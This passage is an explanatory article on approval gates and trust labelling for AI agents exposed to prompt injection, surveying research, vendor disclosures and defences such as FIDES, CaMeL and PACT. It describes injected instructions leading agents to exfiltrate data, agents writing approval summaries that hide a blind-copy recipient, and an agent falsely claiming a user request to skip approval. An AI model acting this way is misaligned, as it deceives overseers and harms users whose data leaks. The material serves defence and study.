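# Human approval of AI agent actions when the agent has read untrusted content

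## What an approval gate does and where untrusted content can enter it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it. The model only produces text. To send an email or delete a file, it writes a tool call, a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments, and the software carries out the call. Agents now read mail, move money, edit files and run commands with the authority of the person whose accounts they use.

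Many AI agents stop and ask for permission before they take more serious actions. An approval gate is the point at which an action waits for someone to allow or refuse it. The approval request is what the approver sees, and the approver is whoever answers it, usually the user but sometimes a second model standing in for the user. For example, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says that the company's ChatGPT agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some kind of approval while running.

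An approval gate depends on the approver knowing what they are allowing and the software then doing exactly that. Both become harder to ensure once the agent reads untrusted content.

### Instructions inside content

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the application's developer wrote or vouched for. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, log entries and database records among its sources. Prompt injection means putting instructions in such content so that a model follows them against its user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight, and one of them leads the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to an attacker.

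A language model cannot reliably ignore instructions that arrive in an email. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, a similar-looking weakness in databases, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data, so that the database engine never runs the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model works on), and it only predicts the next token from the ones so far. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in data, mark which part of the prompt is data, or screen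 incoming text for signs of an attack. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but in David C's judgement they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and the risk may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe another problem that would remain even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. That statement is data, and if it is true, the agent should act on it. An agent that ignores all such claims is useless for the job, but if it believes them, anyone can deceive it by lying. They argue informally from cases like this that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without also blocking some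 legitimate requests. The argument relies on the agent being unable to check the claim when it decides, so it is weaker when the approval is recorded in a system the agent can look up.

Their experiments suggest that current defences cope badly. They wrote 4,200 email scenarios in two versions that differed by a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user had never granted. Two Meta classifiers built to detect injections performed near chance at telling the versions apart (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). The test was hard because the classifiers saw the email without the user's instructions. They also ran an assistant on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, for a user who had asked only for a summary. It sent a reply anyway for 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so it often overstepped even when the email contained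 no false claim. A variant trained specifically to resist injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. The system prompt allowed the assistant to act where it judged that policy permitted, so these rates are weak evidence about newer products with stricter set-ups.

By March 2026, OpenAI was treating prompt injection as a form of social engineering. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email, reported to the company in 2025, that worked in 50% of tests with one user request. OpenAI advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what a deceived agent can do. It says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does damage in the wrong context. An approval gate requires a person to approve the sink action before the agent takes it.

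### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

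The code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's authority, which came from both the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user could not then have directed the compiler to write to the billing file, because the user would have had to supply a capability for that file and would not have had one.

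An agent reading a stranger's email is in much the same position as that compiler. The stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, but the agent can. David C considers the agent's case worse because engineers can repair a compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic code. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a model's output as a proposal and checking it against policy before anything executes, with human approval reserved for high-impact operations. On this view, approval cannot replace the policy checks, but it adds a decision by the person whose authority the agent is about to use.

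### One email in five stages

Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent writes a call to its email tool with the right recipient, the right subject and the report, but adds an argument that sends a blind copy to a stranger's address. The agent's narration, its own description of the action it wants to take, mentions the report, the boss and the subject line but omits the blind copy. Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent. One ordinary way to gain that control would be to hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads while preparing the report.

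Between the user's request and the sent email, the agent proposes an action, a rule determines whether approval is needed, the host application (the program that runs the agent and draws the user's screen) displays a request, an answer arrives, and the action runs.

Untrusted content can have the most influence when the agent proposes an action. It can affect which tool the agent picks, every argument of the call, and the narration that goes with it. The blind copy is added at this stage. The finished call may not show that the address came from a stranger's document unless the software attaches a trust label, a machine-readable mark of where each piece of data came from.

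The rule then lets the call run, blocks it or sends it to an approver. If the rule checks only the tool and its arguments, untrusted content can affect the outcome only through the call itself. Untrusted content has much more influence over a rule that relies on the agent's account of events. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated scenarios, the agent claimed that the user had asked for a change to its stored memory, and that claim alone was enough to skip approval. In guidance that CyberScoop reported in May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries say explicitly that system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Users can also turn off approval requests altogether, and many developers run their coding agents with automatic acceptance on, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. A rule about unfamiliar recipients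 would catch the email only if it checked every field that can hold an address.

Even when the rule sends the call to the user, untrusted content can influence the approval request. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that in coding agents, the agent itself supplies the summary in the approval dialog, so content that steers the agent can steer the summary too. In the example, the user reads that the agent is about to send the report to the boss, which is true but omits the second address, so the user sees no reason to refuse. Trusted rendering, in which trusted code builds the request from the call itself, would show that address. A request can also fail without deception if it is too vague. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a prompt asking whether the agent may "continue", which hides the decision the user has to make.

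When the answer to an approval request comes through a chat in which the agent or other people can also write, a "yes" might not come from the user. Kodathala and colleagues cite an incident from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the agent.

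Finally, the action runs. Whether it matches what the user approved depends more on the software than on the user. Some programs store the call when they request approval and later execute the stored copy. Others execute whatever arguments are in the agent's working state when it resumes, so anything that can alter that state in the meantime can alter the action. With these programs, the user could read and approve an email that has no blind copy, and the blind copy could be added before the email is sent.

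### Who answers for a misleading request

Researchers at the security firms Checkmarx and Wiz have shown that released coding agents can display approval requests that mislead the user about what will happen. This matters because so much security advice relies on approval. SC Media reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, recommends explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, to limit the harm when an injection gets past the other defences. eSecurity Planet's *AI Safety Prompts Abused to Trigger Remote Code Execution* describes many organisations as relying on approval dialogs as their last line of defence. OpenAI tells users to check carefully that an action looks right when an agent asks them to confirm it.

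Not all vendors accepted that the findings were theirs to fix. Anthropic classed Checkmarx's report as informational, and Microsoft replied that the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*. Wiz reported its own finding to six vendors. According to Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, Amazon Web Services, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report and then stopped responding, and Anthropic rejected it as "outside our threat model". Anthropic reasoned that a user who trusts a directory and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

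Anthropic later told Wiz that the rejection was an automatic reply from its triage system, and that a warning covering the case had shipped on 5 February 2026, nine days before it received the report. ThreatCluster reproduces Wiz's text with this update. The two accounts are not fully consistent, because Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 of Claude Code, while Wiz's table lists version 2.1.42 next to the rejection.

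The argument about ownership has some merit, since a step that left the user no responsibility would hardly count as approval. But it holds only if the request showed the user what they were approving, and the researchers disputed that it did. Weng takes the vendors' response to the Checkmarx disclosure as a sign that the field has not agreed on what an approval should guarantee.

### The two-part test

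Kodathala and colleagues propose a two-part test for approval of agent actions, based on login and payment security. A second login factor protects an account because an attacker who has the first factor can't get the second. If someone types both a password and a one-time code into the same fraudulent page, the attacker gets both, and the second factor adds no protection. European payment rules also require the code to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so that nobody can use it for another transaction. For agents, this means that compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs.

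A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat is not independent of the agent. A one-time code sent to the user's phone does not identify the action, so it could authorize any call. An approval that covers a whole session without specifying the exact arguments could allow a different action later.

The formal version is stricter. Let Reach(*A*) stand for everything the agent *A* controls: its memory and context, the tools it can call, every surface it can write to (including the chat with the user), the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. Let Δ be a complete description of one action. A mechanism passes if, against any efficient attacker who controls Reach(*A*), and with an honest user, there is only a negligible probability that some action Δ\* runs without the user having approved either Δ\* itself or a standing grant whose limits it satisfies. It fails if the attacker can do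 any of the following:

- read or reconstruct a valid answer
- forge an answer
- answer through a channel the agent can reach
- change what the user sees, outside a region marked as untrusted, by any means other than changing the action
- use an approval of Δ to run a different action
- use one approval twice, or in another session

The blind copy shows why what the user sees belongs on that list. Suppose the user approves the action on their own phone, and the software ties the approval to the exact call, including the hidden recipient. The record is accurate, but the user agreed to a sentence that the agent wrote, so control of the agent was enough to obtain the approval.

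The test assumes a severe threat model. Kodathala and colleagues let the attacker choose every tool call and every word of narration, repeat requests at will, alter arguments after approval and impersonate the owner on any channel the agent can reach. They trust the user's device and a separate machine, the gateway, through which every consequential action must pass. The user is honest but may be inattentive. Weng makes much the same assumptions. The attacker controls the agent's reasoning, its calls, its summaries and whatever it writes to the screen, but not the program that intercepts its actions or the channel that carries approvals. Many real injections will give the attacker less control, since a hostile web page can steer a model without taking over the computer it runs on. Under this threat model, any approval routine that runs inside the agent's own process fails on independence,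 however careful its design, and Kodathala and colleagues leave those verdicts out of their audit counts.

They also call the test necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still consent to something harmful that the request displayed truthfully. Even when the second address is in plain view, the user may assume it belongs to the boss's assistant and approve, or may not read that far. Weng has a similar reservation about his own design, which guarantees that the display is faithful but not that anyone understands it. The travel refund is harder still, because a request can show the correct payee and amount while the false claim, that the head of department agreed, appears nowhere in the action. The user may be able to phone the department to check, which the agent perhaps could not do, but nothing in the gate indicates that they need to.

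## Labelling content by trust and carrying the label to the tool call

In the blind-copy case, the address came from a stranger's document, but the finished tool call contained only the address. Information-flow control, a technique computer scientists developed in the 1970s, keeps a record of where data came from. Every piece of data carries a label, and the software works out a label for anything it computes from that data. Before an action runs, ordinary code compares the labels using a fixed rule, so the wording of a hostile email doesn't affect the result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how to apply the technique to agents.

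### Integrity, confidentiality and the joining rule

An integrity label records whether data may steer actions, and a confidentiality label records who may see the data. In the simplest scheme, integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). For example, a page on the open web is untrusted and public, while a salary record from the company's database is trusted and secret.

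The labels have an order, written ⊑, in which the less restrictive label comes first, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. A value computed from several inputs takes the most restrictive label among them. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write it,

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

ℓ means "the label of", and ⊔, the join, combines two labels into the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. So T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. The two kinds of label join separately, so a note that draws on both the web page and the salary record is untrusted and secret.

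A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent is answering Alex's email. A message from Priya previewing the quarterly sales is labelled {Alex, Priya}, and a message from Marco asking about those sales is labelled {Alex, Marco}. A reply based on both messages may go only to people on both lists, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own authority. The label guards against an indiscreet reply here, even though no attacker is involved.

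A policy sets the most restrictive label that a tool will accept, both for the decision to call it and for each argument. The software allows a call to tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ if

ℓ(*f*) ⊑ π(*f*) and ℓ(*a*ᵢ) ⊑ π(*a*ᵢ) for every *i*

where π is the policy's limit and ℓ(*f*) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool. Kolluri and colleagues think two policies cover most practical cases. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The second covers tools that send data out, and allows a call only if every recipient already has the right to read what it sends. The second policy used alone would not stop an injection from triggering the call, as Costa and colleagues point out, but it limits what the attacker can get out of it.

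### One email, two recipients

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss, an example that Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, also use. In the first case the user types the boss's address. In the second the agent takes the address from the page. If the software could trace every value to its origin, the labels would be:

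| Part of the call | Recipient typed by the user | Recipient taken from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the email tool | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Recipient | trusted, public | **untrusted**, public |
| Body (summary of the page) | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| All of these joined | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |

A policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body allows the first call and stops the second. The software can then refuse the action or ask a person. If each call has only a single label, as in the last row, the two calls look the same, and the policy must either block a normal request or let text from the page determine who gets the mail.

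The label doesn't reflect anyone's intentions. If the user had asked the agent to write to the contact address on the page, that address would still be labelled untrusted, just like one an attacker had planted. Endorsement is a deliberate step that allows the agent to treat untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built can ask the user to endorse a stored piece of data, which the software then relabels as trusted.

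### Why one web page makes everything untrusted

The table requires a record of where each argument came from, which the software usually lacks when a language model writes the arguments. The model reads the user's request and the web page together, so anything it writes afterwards may depend on either. The boss's address probably came from the request, but the page could have led the model to write a different one.

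Costa and colleagues therefore begin with the safe assumption. Their basic tracker joins the labels of all messages in the conversation and applies the result to everything the model writes next. Once the page is in the conversation, the tool choice, the recipient and the body are all untrusted in both of the cases above, and the policy stops both emails. Such an agent is secure but can do very little after opening its first web page.

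One response is to label more finely. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that finds a smaller set of messages that would have produced much the same output, regenerates the output from those alone, and gives it their labels. FIDES and CaMeL, the two best-known systems of this kind, instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted values from the planner

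Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call their system FIDES. It follows a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 under the name Dual LLM. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. With the email to the boss, it works like this:

1. The agent fetches the web page. The page's label is more restrictive than the conversation's, so the software stores the page in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
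2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The software stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner writes the email call, with the address from the user's request and the name of the second variable as the body. It has read nothing untrusted, so the tool choice and the recipient are both trusted.
4. The software swaps the name for the summary, checks the labels against the policy and sends the email.

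These are the labels in the first column of the table. An instruction on the page to send the mail elsewhere never reaches the planner, but it does reach the quarantined model, so the page can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary.

For some tasks, the planner needs information from untrusted content before it can choose the next step. If the user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, the planner has to know whether there is one. It can open the variable and read the emails, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and stays that way. FIDES lets the planner instead require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which the software enforces as the model generates its answer. The label records the format along with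 the origin, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. A hostile email can still cause the wrong answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, and left out the fixed formats, which few of the tasks needed. For the security test, they paired the user tasks with AgentDojo's injection tasks and used one strong type of attack. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scorer counted three against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues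 inspected these by hand and concluded that they were not real injections.

The labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, which a developer facing unknown attacks could not do. The zero result shows that the policies work when the labels are correct.

The cost appears in the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

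| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, one label for the whole context, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES beat the basic tracker by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble handling the variables. In the other three environments, it recovered only part of what the basic tracker had lost. Some of the remaining failures occur because the policy works as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent, even though the user wanted it done.

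### CaMeL: planning before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent fetches any data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), its planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program for the task. For the email to the boss, the program would fetch the page, have a quarantined model summarise it and send the summary to the address in the request. An interpreter runs the program and, according to *ToolFence* (2026), labels each intermediate result with its provenance (where it came from) and carries the label through later steps. CaMeL checks these labels against its policies before every tool call.

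The contents of the page can affect which branch of the program runs, but they cannot add a call that the program doesn't contain. This makes CaMeL less flexible than FIDES. A FIDES planner that gets stuck can read a variable's contents and accept the untrusted label, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees what the tools return. CaMeL's planner would have trouble with a to-do list that arrives by email, because the steps are in the email.

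Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five language models on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it. They set no policies, so the drop comes from the fixed program alone. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected system, though the gap was modest for the strongest models. In *ToolFence*'s own AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was much slower than defences that only filter or rephrase the input. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as exceptions that redirect a program, make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a special-purpose language instead.

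The 0.2% matters because Peters-Gill and colleagues showed where this kind of protection fails. They built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to retrieve job applicants' details and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent ran CaMeL correctly. The coordinator treated the database results as untrusted, but it included the summary in its instructions to the last agent. An agent treats such instructions as its user's request, so the last agent trusted the text, and an instruction hidden in the database led it to also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

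They also prove, under a mild assumption, that any such hierarchy of separately protected agents fails their strict definition of security if even one tool returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the values. With that change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the number of completed tasks fell somewhat further.

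### Judging each argument by its role

Fan and colleagues let the planner read the page. Their monitor, PACT, then checks where the value of each tool-call argument came from and what the argument does. It gives every argument one of six roles. A *target* is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or a file path. A *command* is an executable instruction, a *credential* is a secret, *content* is text to pass on, a *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* argument changes how the tool behaves. PACT allows a web page to supply content but not a target.

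PACT ranks sources from external data at the bottom, through tool output and the user, to trusted constants at the top. When two values combine, the result keeps both lists of sources and takes the lower trust level:

merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

where *O* is the set of sources and τ the level of trust. (The full rule also carries forward any checks that a value still has to pass.) This is the same joining rule with the scale turned round, so that a low value means little trust. Before a call runs, the monitor requires each argument to reach the minimum trust for its role and to have no forbidden source. Keeping the sources from one step to the next matters too. When Fan and colleagues switched that off in a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80%.

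In 17 scenarios where they supplied the correct provenance themselves, PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. Their version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. They then ran the full system on AgentDojo, where PACT had to work out roles and provenance for itself. The percentages of user tasks completed were:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
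|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 |

CaMeL blocked all the attacks on every model, and PACT did so on three. For the two weakest models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper's figures for PACT are inconsistent, with 100% of attacks blocked in the results table and 96.3% in the text.

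The gain in completed tasks over CaMeL looks real, but this is a weak test of security. With no defence, the models already resisted between 88.9% and 96.3% of the 27 injection tasks, so "100% security" means stopping the one to three attacks per model that had succeeded.

The comparison with FIDES is also doubtful. Fan and colleagues say FIDES judges each call as a whole, but Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient and accepts an untrusted message, which is the distinction PACT is supposed to add. In Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, FIDES let some attacks through on every model, whereas Costa and colleagues counted none with policies on, so the two groups probably did not test the same thing.

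PACT's main weakness is that it has to infer provenance after the planner has mixed its inputs together. It looks for exact matches between arguments and earlier data, then applies rules of thumb, and uses a language model for the rest. When in doubt, it chooses the more cautious label. On 20 real tools, it identified the role correctly 87.1% of the time and the provenance 77.4% of the time. FIDES and CaMeL avoid most of this guesswork by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but they complete fewer tasks as a result. PACT also doesn't cover harmful text inside a permitted body, or calls to a dangerous tool with harmless-looking arguments that the model wrote itself.

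### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has added a version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced it on 20 May 2026 as an experimental feature starting with version 1.3.0. In June 2026, the documentation still listed it as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version to follow.

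Each label covers integrity, which is trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality, which is public, private or "user identity". User identity is the most sensitive level, for things like passwords and personal data. A developer can label each item that a tool returns or give the tool one integrity label for all its output. If the developer does neither, the output gets the combined label of the tool's inputs. Tools that act on the world have declared limits on what they accept. For example, a tool that writes files can be set not to run in an untrusted context, and one that posts public comments can be set to reject private data.

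Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. Even if the agent obeys and reads the file, the framework blocks the comment because the contents are labelled private. By default, the agent wouldn't read the report directly, because the framework stores untrusted results in variables, as in the original FIDES. Developers can switch this off, leaving only the policy checks.

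These checks compare a tool's limits with a single label for everything the model has read so far, so they are coarser than the policy in the original paper, which could treat a recipient and a message differently. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Microsoft has proposed a format for it that can attach a separate label to each argument of a call. GitHub's MCP server can already send labels with its results. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can use these labels if the user turns on an experimental setting, but only for selected GitHub tools.

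### Wrong labels, and labels that spread too far

All these systems rely on incoming data being labelled correctly. GitHub's server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. This is reasonable if only colleagues can write there, but a colleague might paste in an error log or a customer's email, and any outsider's text in it would then be labelled trusted too. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though someone may have shared it more widely.

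A system might also upgrade a document to trusted once a prompt-injection classifier has passed it. The whole guarantee would then depend on the classifier, and the two classifiers that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested did little better than guessing on false claims of authority.

In its launch post, Microsoft said the framework would treat output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the later documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The newer default is much safer, because under the old one, forgetting a label silently turned off the protection.

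Labelling too much as untrusted does less damage, but it makes an agent tiresome to use. Microsoft acknowledges that after one untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. In one Slack task, Costa and colleagues saw the planner make its context untrusted by fetching a list of channels it didn't need.

The same caution would apply to the travel refund from the previous section. The department head's approval comes in an email, so the software labels it untrusted, and a strict policy stops the refund even if the approval is genuine. Labels prevent an agent from acting on false claims, but they don't help it work out which claims are true.

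### Conversation history that a caller can forge

Microsoft says its policy checks work because an attacker cannot manipulate the labels. Whether this is true depends on where the software stores the conversation history. Many agents run as a service that stores nothing between requests, and some of these accept the earlier conversation from the caller, who can then alter it.

A conversation history contains the agent's tool calls and their results as well as people's messages, so a caller who can edit it can forge those too. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, warns that a made-up result can mislead the model about what a tool returned. In the toolkit's Python version, a tool call at the end of the history runs as soon as the agent starts, even though the model didn't choose it. The history lacks proof that the application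 wrote each entry. If trust labels are stored in the same history, a caller who can edit it can presumably mark their own text as trusted.

Strands Agents advises developers to build the conversation history only from their own application's records, stored where nobody else can write to them. It provides code to remove tool calls from the end of the history for applications that have to accept it from outside. This prevents outsiders from using the history to call a tool directly, but forged results and injected text earlier in the history still reach the model.

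## Deciding between blocking an action and asking a person

If a tool call's labels satisfy the policy, the software can run it. If they don't, the software can block the call and return an error to the agent, ask a person whether to allow it, or have the agent replan. Replanning means finding a way to do the task without letting untrusted data influence the action. For example, the agent could take the boss's address from the user's contacts instead of from a web page.

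Replanning is less likely to work after the agent has read hostile text, because the text stays in its context and can influence the next attempt too. The software checks each attempt against the same policy, so repeating a call isn't enough to get it past a block. In most of the failed runs in tests by Kolluri and colleagues, the agent repeatedly proposed calls that failed the policy checks. If the software asks a person instead of blocking, each of these attempts becomes another approval request.

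### Classifying actions by the harm they could do

Labels show who could have influenced an action, but not how much damage it could do or whether the user could undo it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, sorts actions by risk. Agents may read data on their own. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or a separate channel. The classification can also depend on circumstances, such as the time of day or a sudden burst of requests. If nobody answers in time, the software should normally block the action.

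AWS warns against using a language model for this classification if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent. An email that describes a transfer as routine could mislead the classifier as easily as it misled the agent. The decision should follow fixed rules, and a model's output can be at most an extra input that is rechecked against those rules.

The table below combines AWS's tiers, which don't use trust labels, with the policies of Kolluri and colleagues, which don't rank consequential actions by potential harm. It also adds reversibility. Neither source proposed this combination. Data "steers" an action if it influenced the choice of tool or any argument that determines where the action goes or what it affects, such as a recipient, a payee or a file path.

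| What the action does | Only trusted data steers it | Untrusted data steers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data without changing or sending anything | run | run, and label the result |
| Makes a change the user can undo | run | replan, otherwise ask |
| Sends data that every recipient may already read | run | replan, otherwise ask |
| Sends data that some recipient may not already read | run | replan, otherwise **block** |
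| Moves money or permanently deletes data | ask | replan, otherwise **block** |

The third row is stricter than the policies of Kolluri and colleagues, which would let such a message go out even if untrusted data had triggered it. The last row requires approval even when all the labels are fine, because checking labels cannot reveal that an agent has misunderstood its user. Kolluri and colleagues also say that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a safeguard against the model's own mistakes.

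Suppose the software can trace where each argument in a tool call came from, and the user asks the agent to email a confidential report to the boss. If the user typed the boss's address and the call has no other recipient, the software allows the email. If the call includes a blind copy to an address from a stranger's document, the software rejects it, and the agent can try again without the extra recipient. The user gets what they asked for without having to judge the stranger's address. If the user instead asks the agent to send a public leaflet to the contact address on a web page, the agent has to use an address from the page, so rejecting the call would not help. The software would then ask the user for approval, and the request should show both the address and the page it came from.

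The last row is awkward for a company whose agent pays invoices, because the payee's bank details arrive in the invoice. The agent can replan by taking the details from the company's own list of suppliers, and a person can pay new suppliers by hand. Similarly, for the travel refund from earlier, the agent can look for the department head's approval in the expenses system. If it isn't there, the refund waits until a person handles it.

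### What Microsoft and OpenAI do after a violation

By default, Microsoft's Agent Framework blocks a tool call that violates its policy and returns an error to the agent. Developers can turn on an option that asks the user for approval instead. The user sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the block, and can override the block. Microsoft recommends blocking for production systems in low-trust environments, and suggests the approval option for interactive use, development and testing. A third mode only tracks the labels, so that developers can find out what the policy would have blocked.

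Microsoft calls these approvals "coarse" and plans to give users a better explanation of why they are being asked. A label gives users little help in deciding whether to approve an action. In Microsoft's bug-report example, a user who saw the word "private" in the request would know that something confidential was involved, but not that a stranger's report had led the agent to fetch the file of secrets.

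ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url that detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Even opening a link could do this, if the web address contains the information. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI says such cases are rare because the model usually refuses the injected instruction, but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses between asking and blocking. Seeing the information helps the user judge the request better than a label would, though they still have to work out why the agent wants to send it.

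### How an attacker can choose the question

If the system asks a person after every violation, nothing forbidden runs without permission and no task fails outright, but an attacker can trigger a request by causing a violation. In Microsoft's example, the person who wrote the bug report controls whether a request appears, which file it concerns and where the contents would go. Blocking the action would end the attack, while asking gives it a chance of success, and the attacker can file another bug report if the user refuses. Each further request also adds to approval fatigue.

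Kolluri and colleagues say that an attacker cannot manipulate when the agent in their system asks for approval, because fixed policy checks trigger the request. An attacker cannot suppress a request that the policy requires, but an attacker who controls what the agent proposes can still cause one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might also manipulate the information in the request, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

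### Robust declassification

Programming-language researchers have analysed a closely related problem. They start from noninterference, a condition under which secret data never affects public data and untrusted data never affects trusted data. Few useful programs satisfy it. Even a password checker must reveal whether a guess was correct, which gives away a little about the password. Programs therefore need endorsement and declassification, which deliberately lowers a confidentiality label. An attacker may be able to exploit either one.

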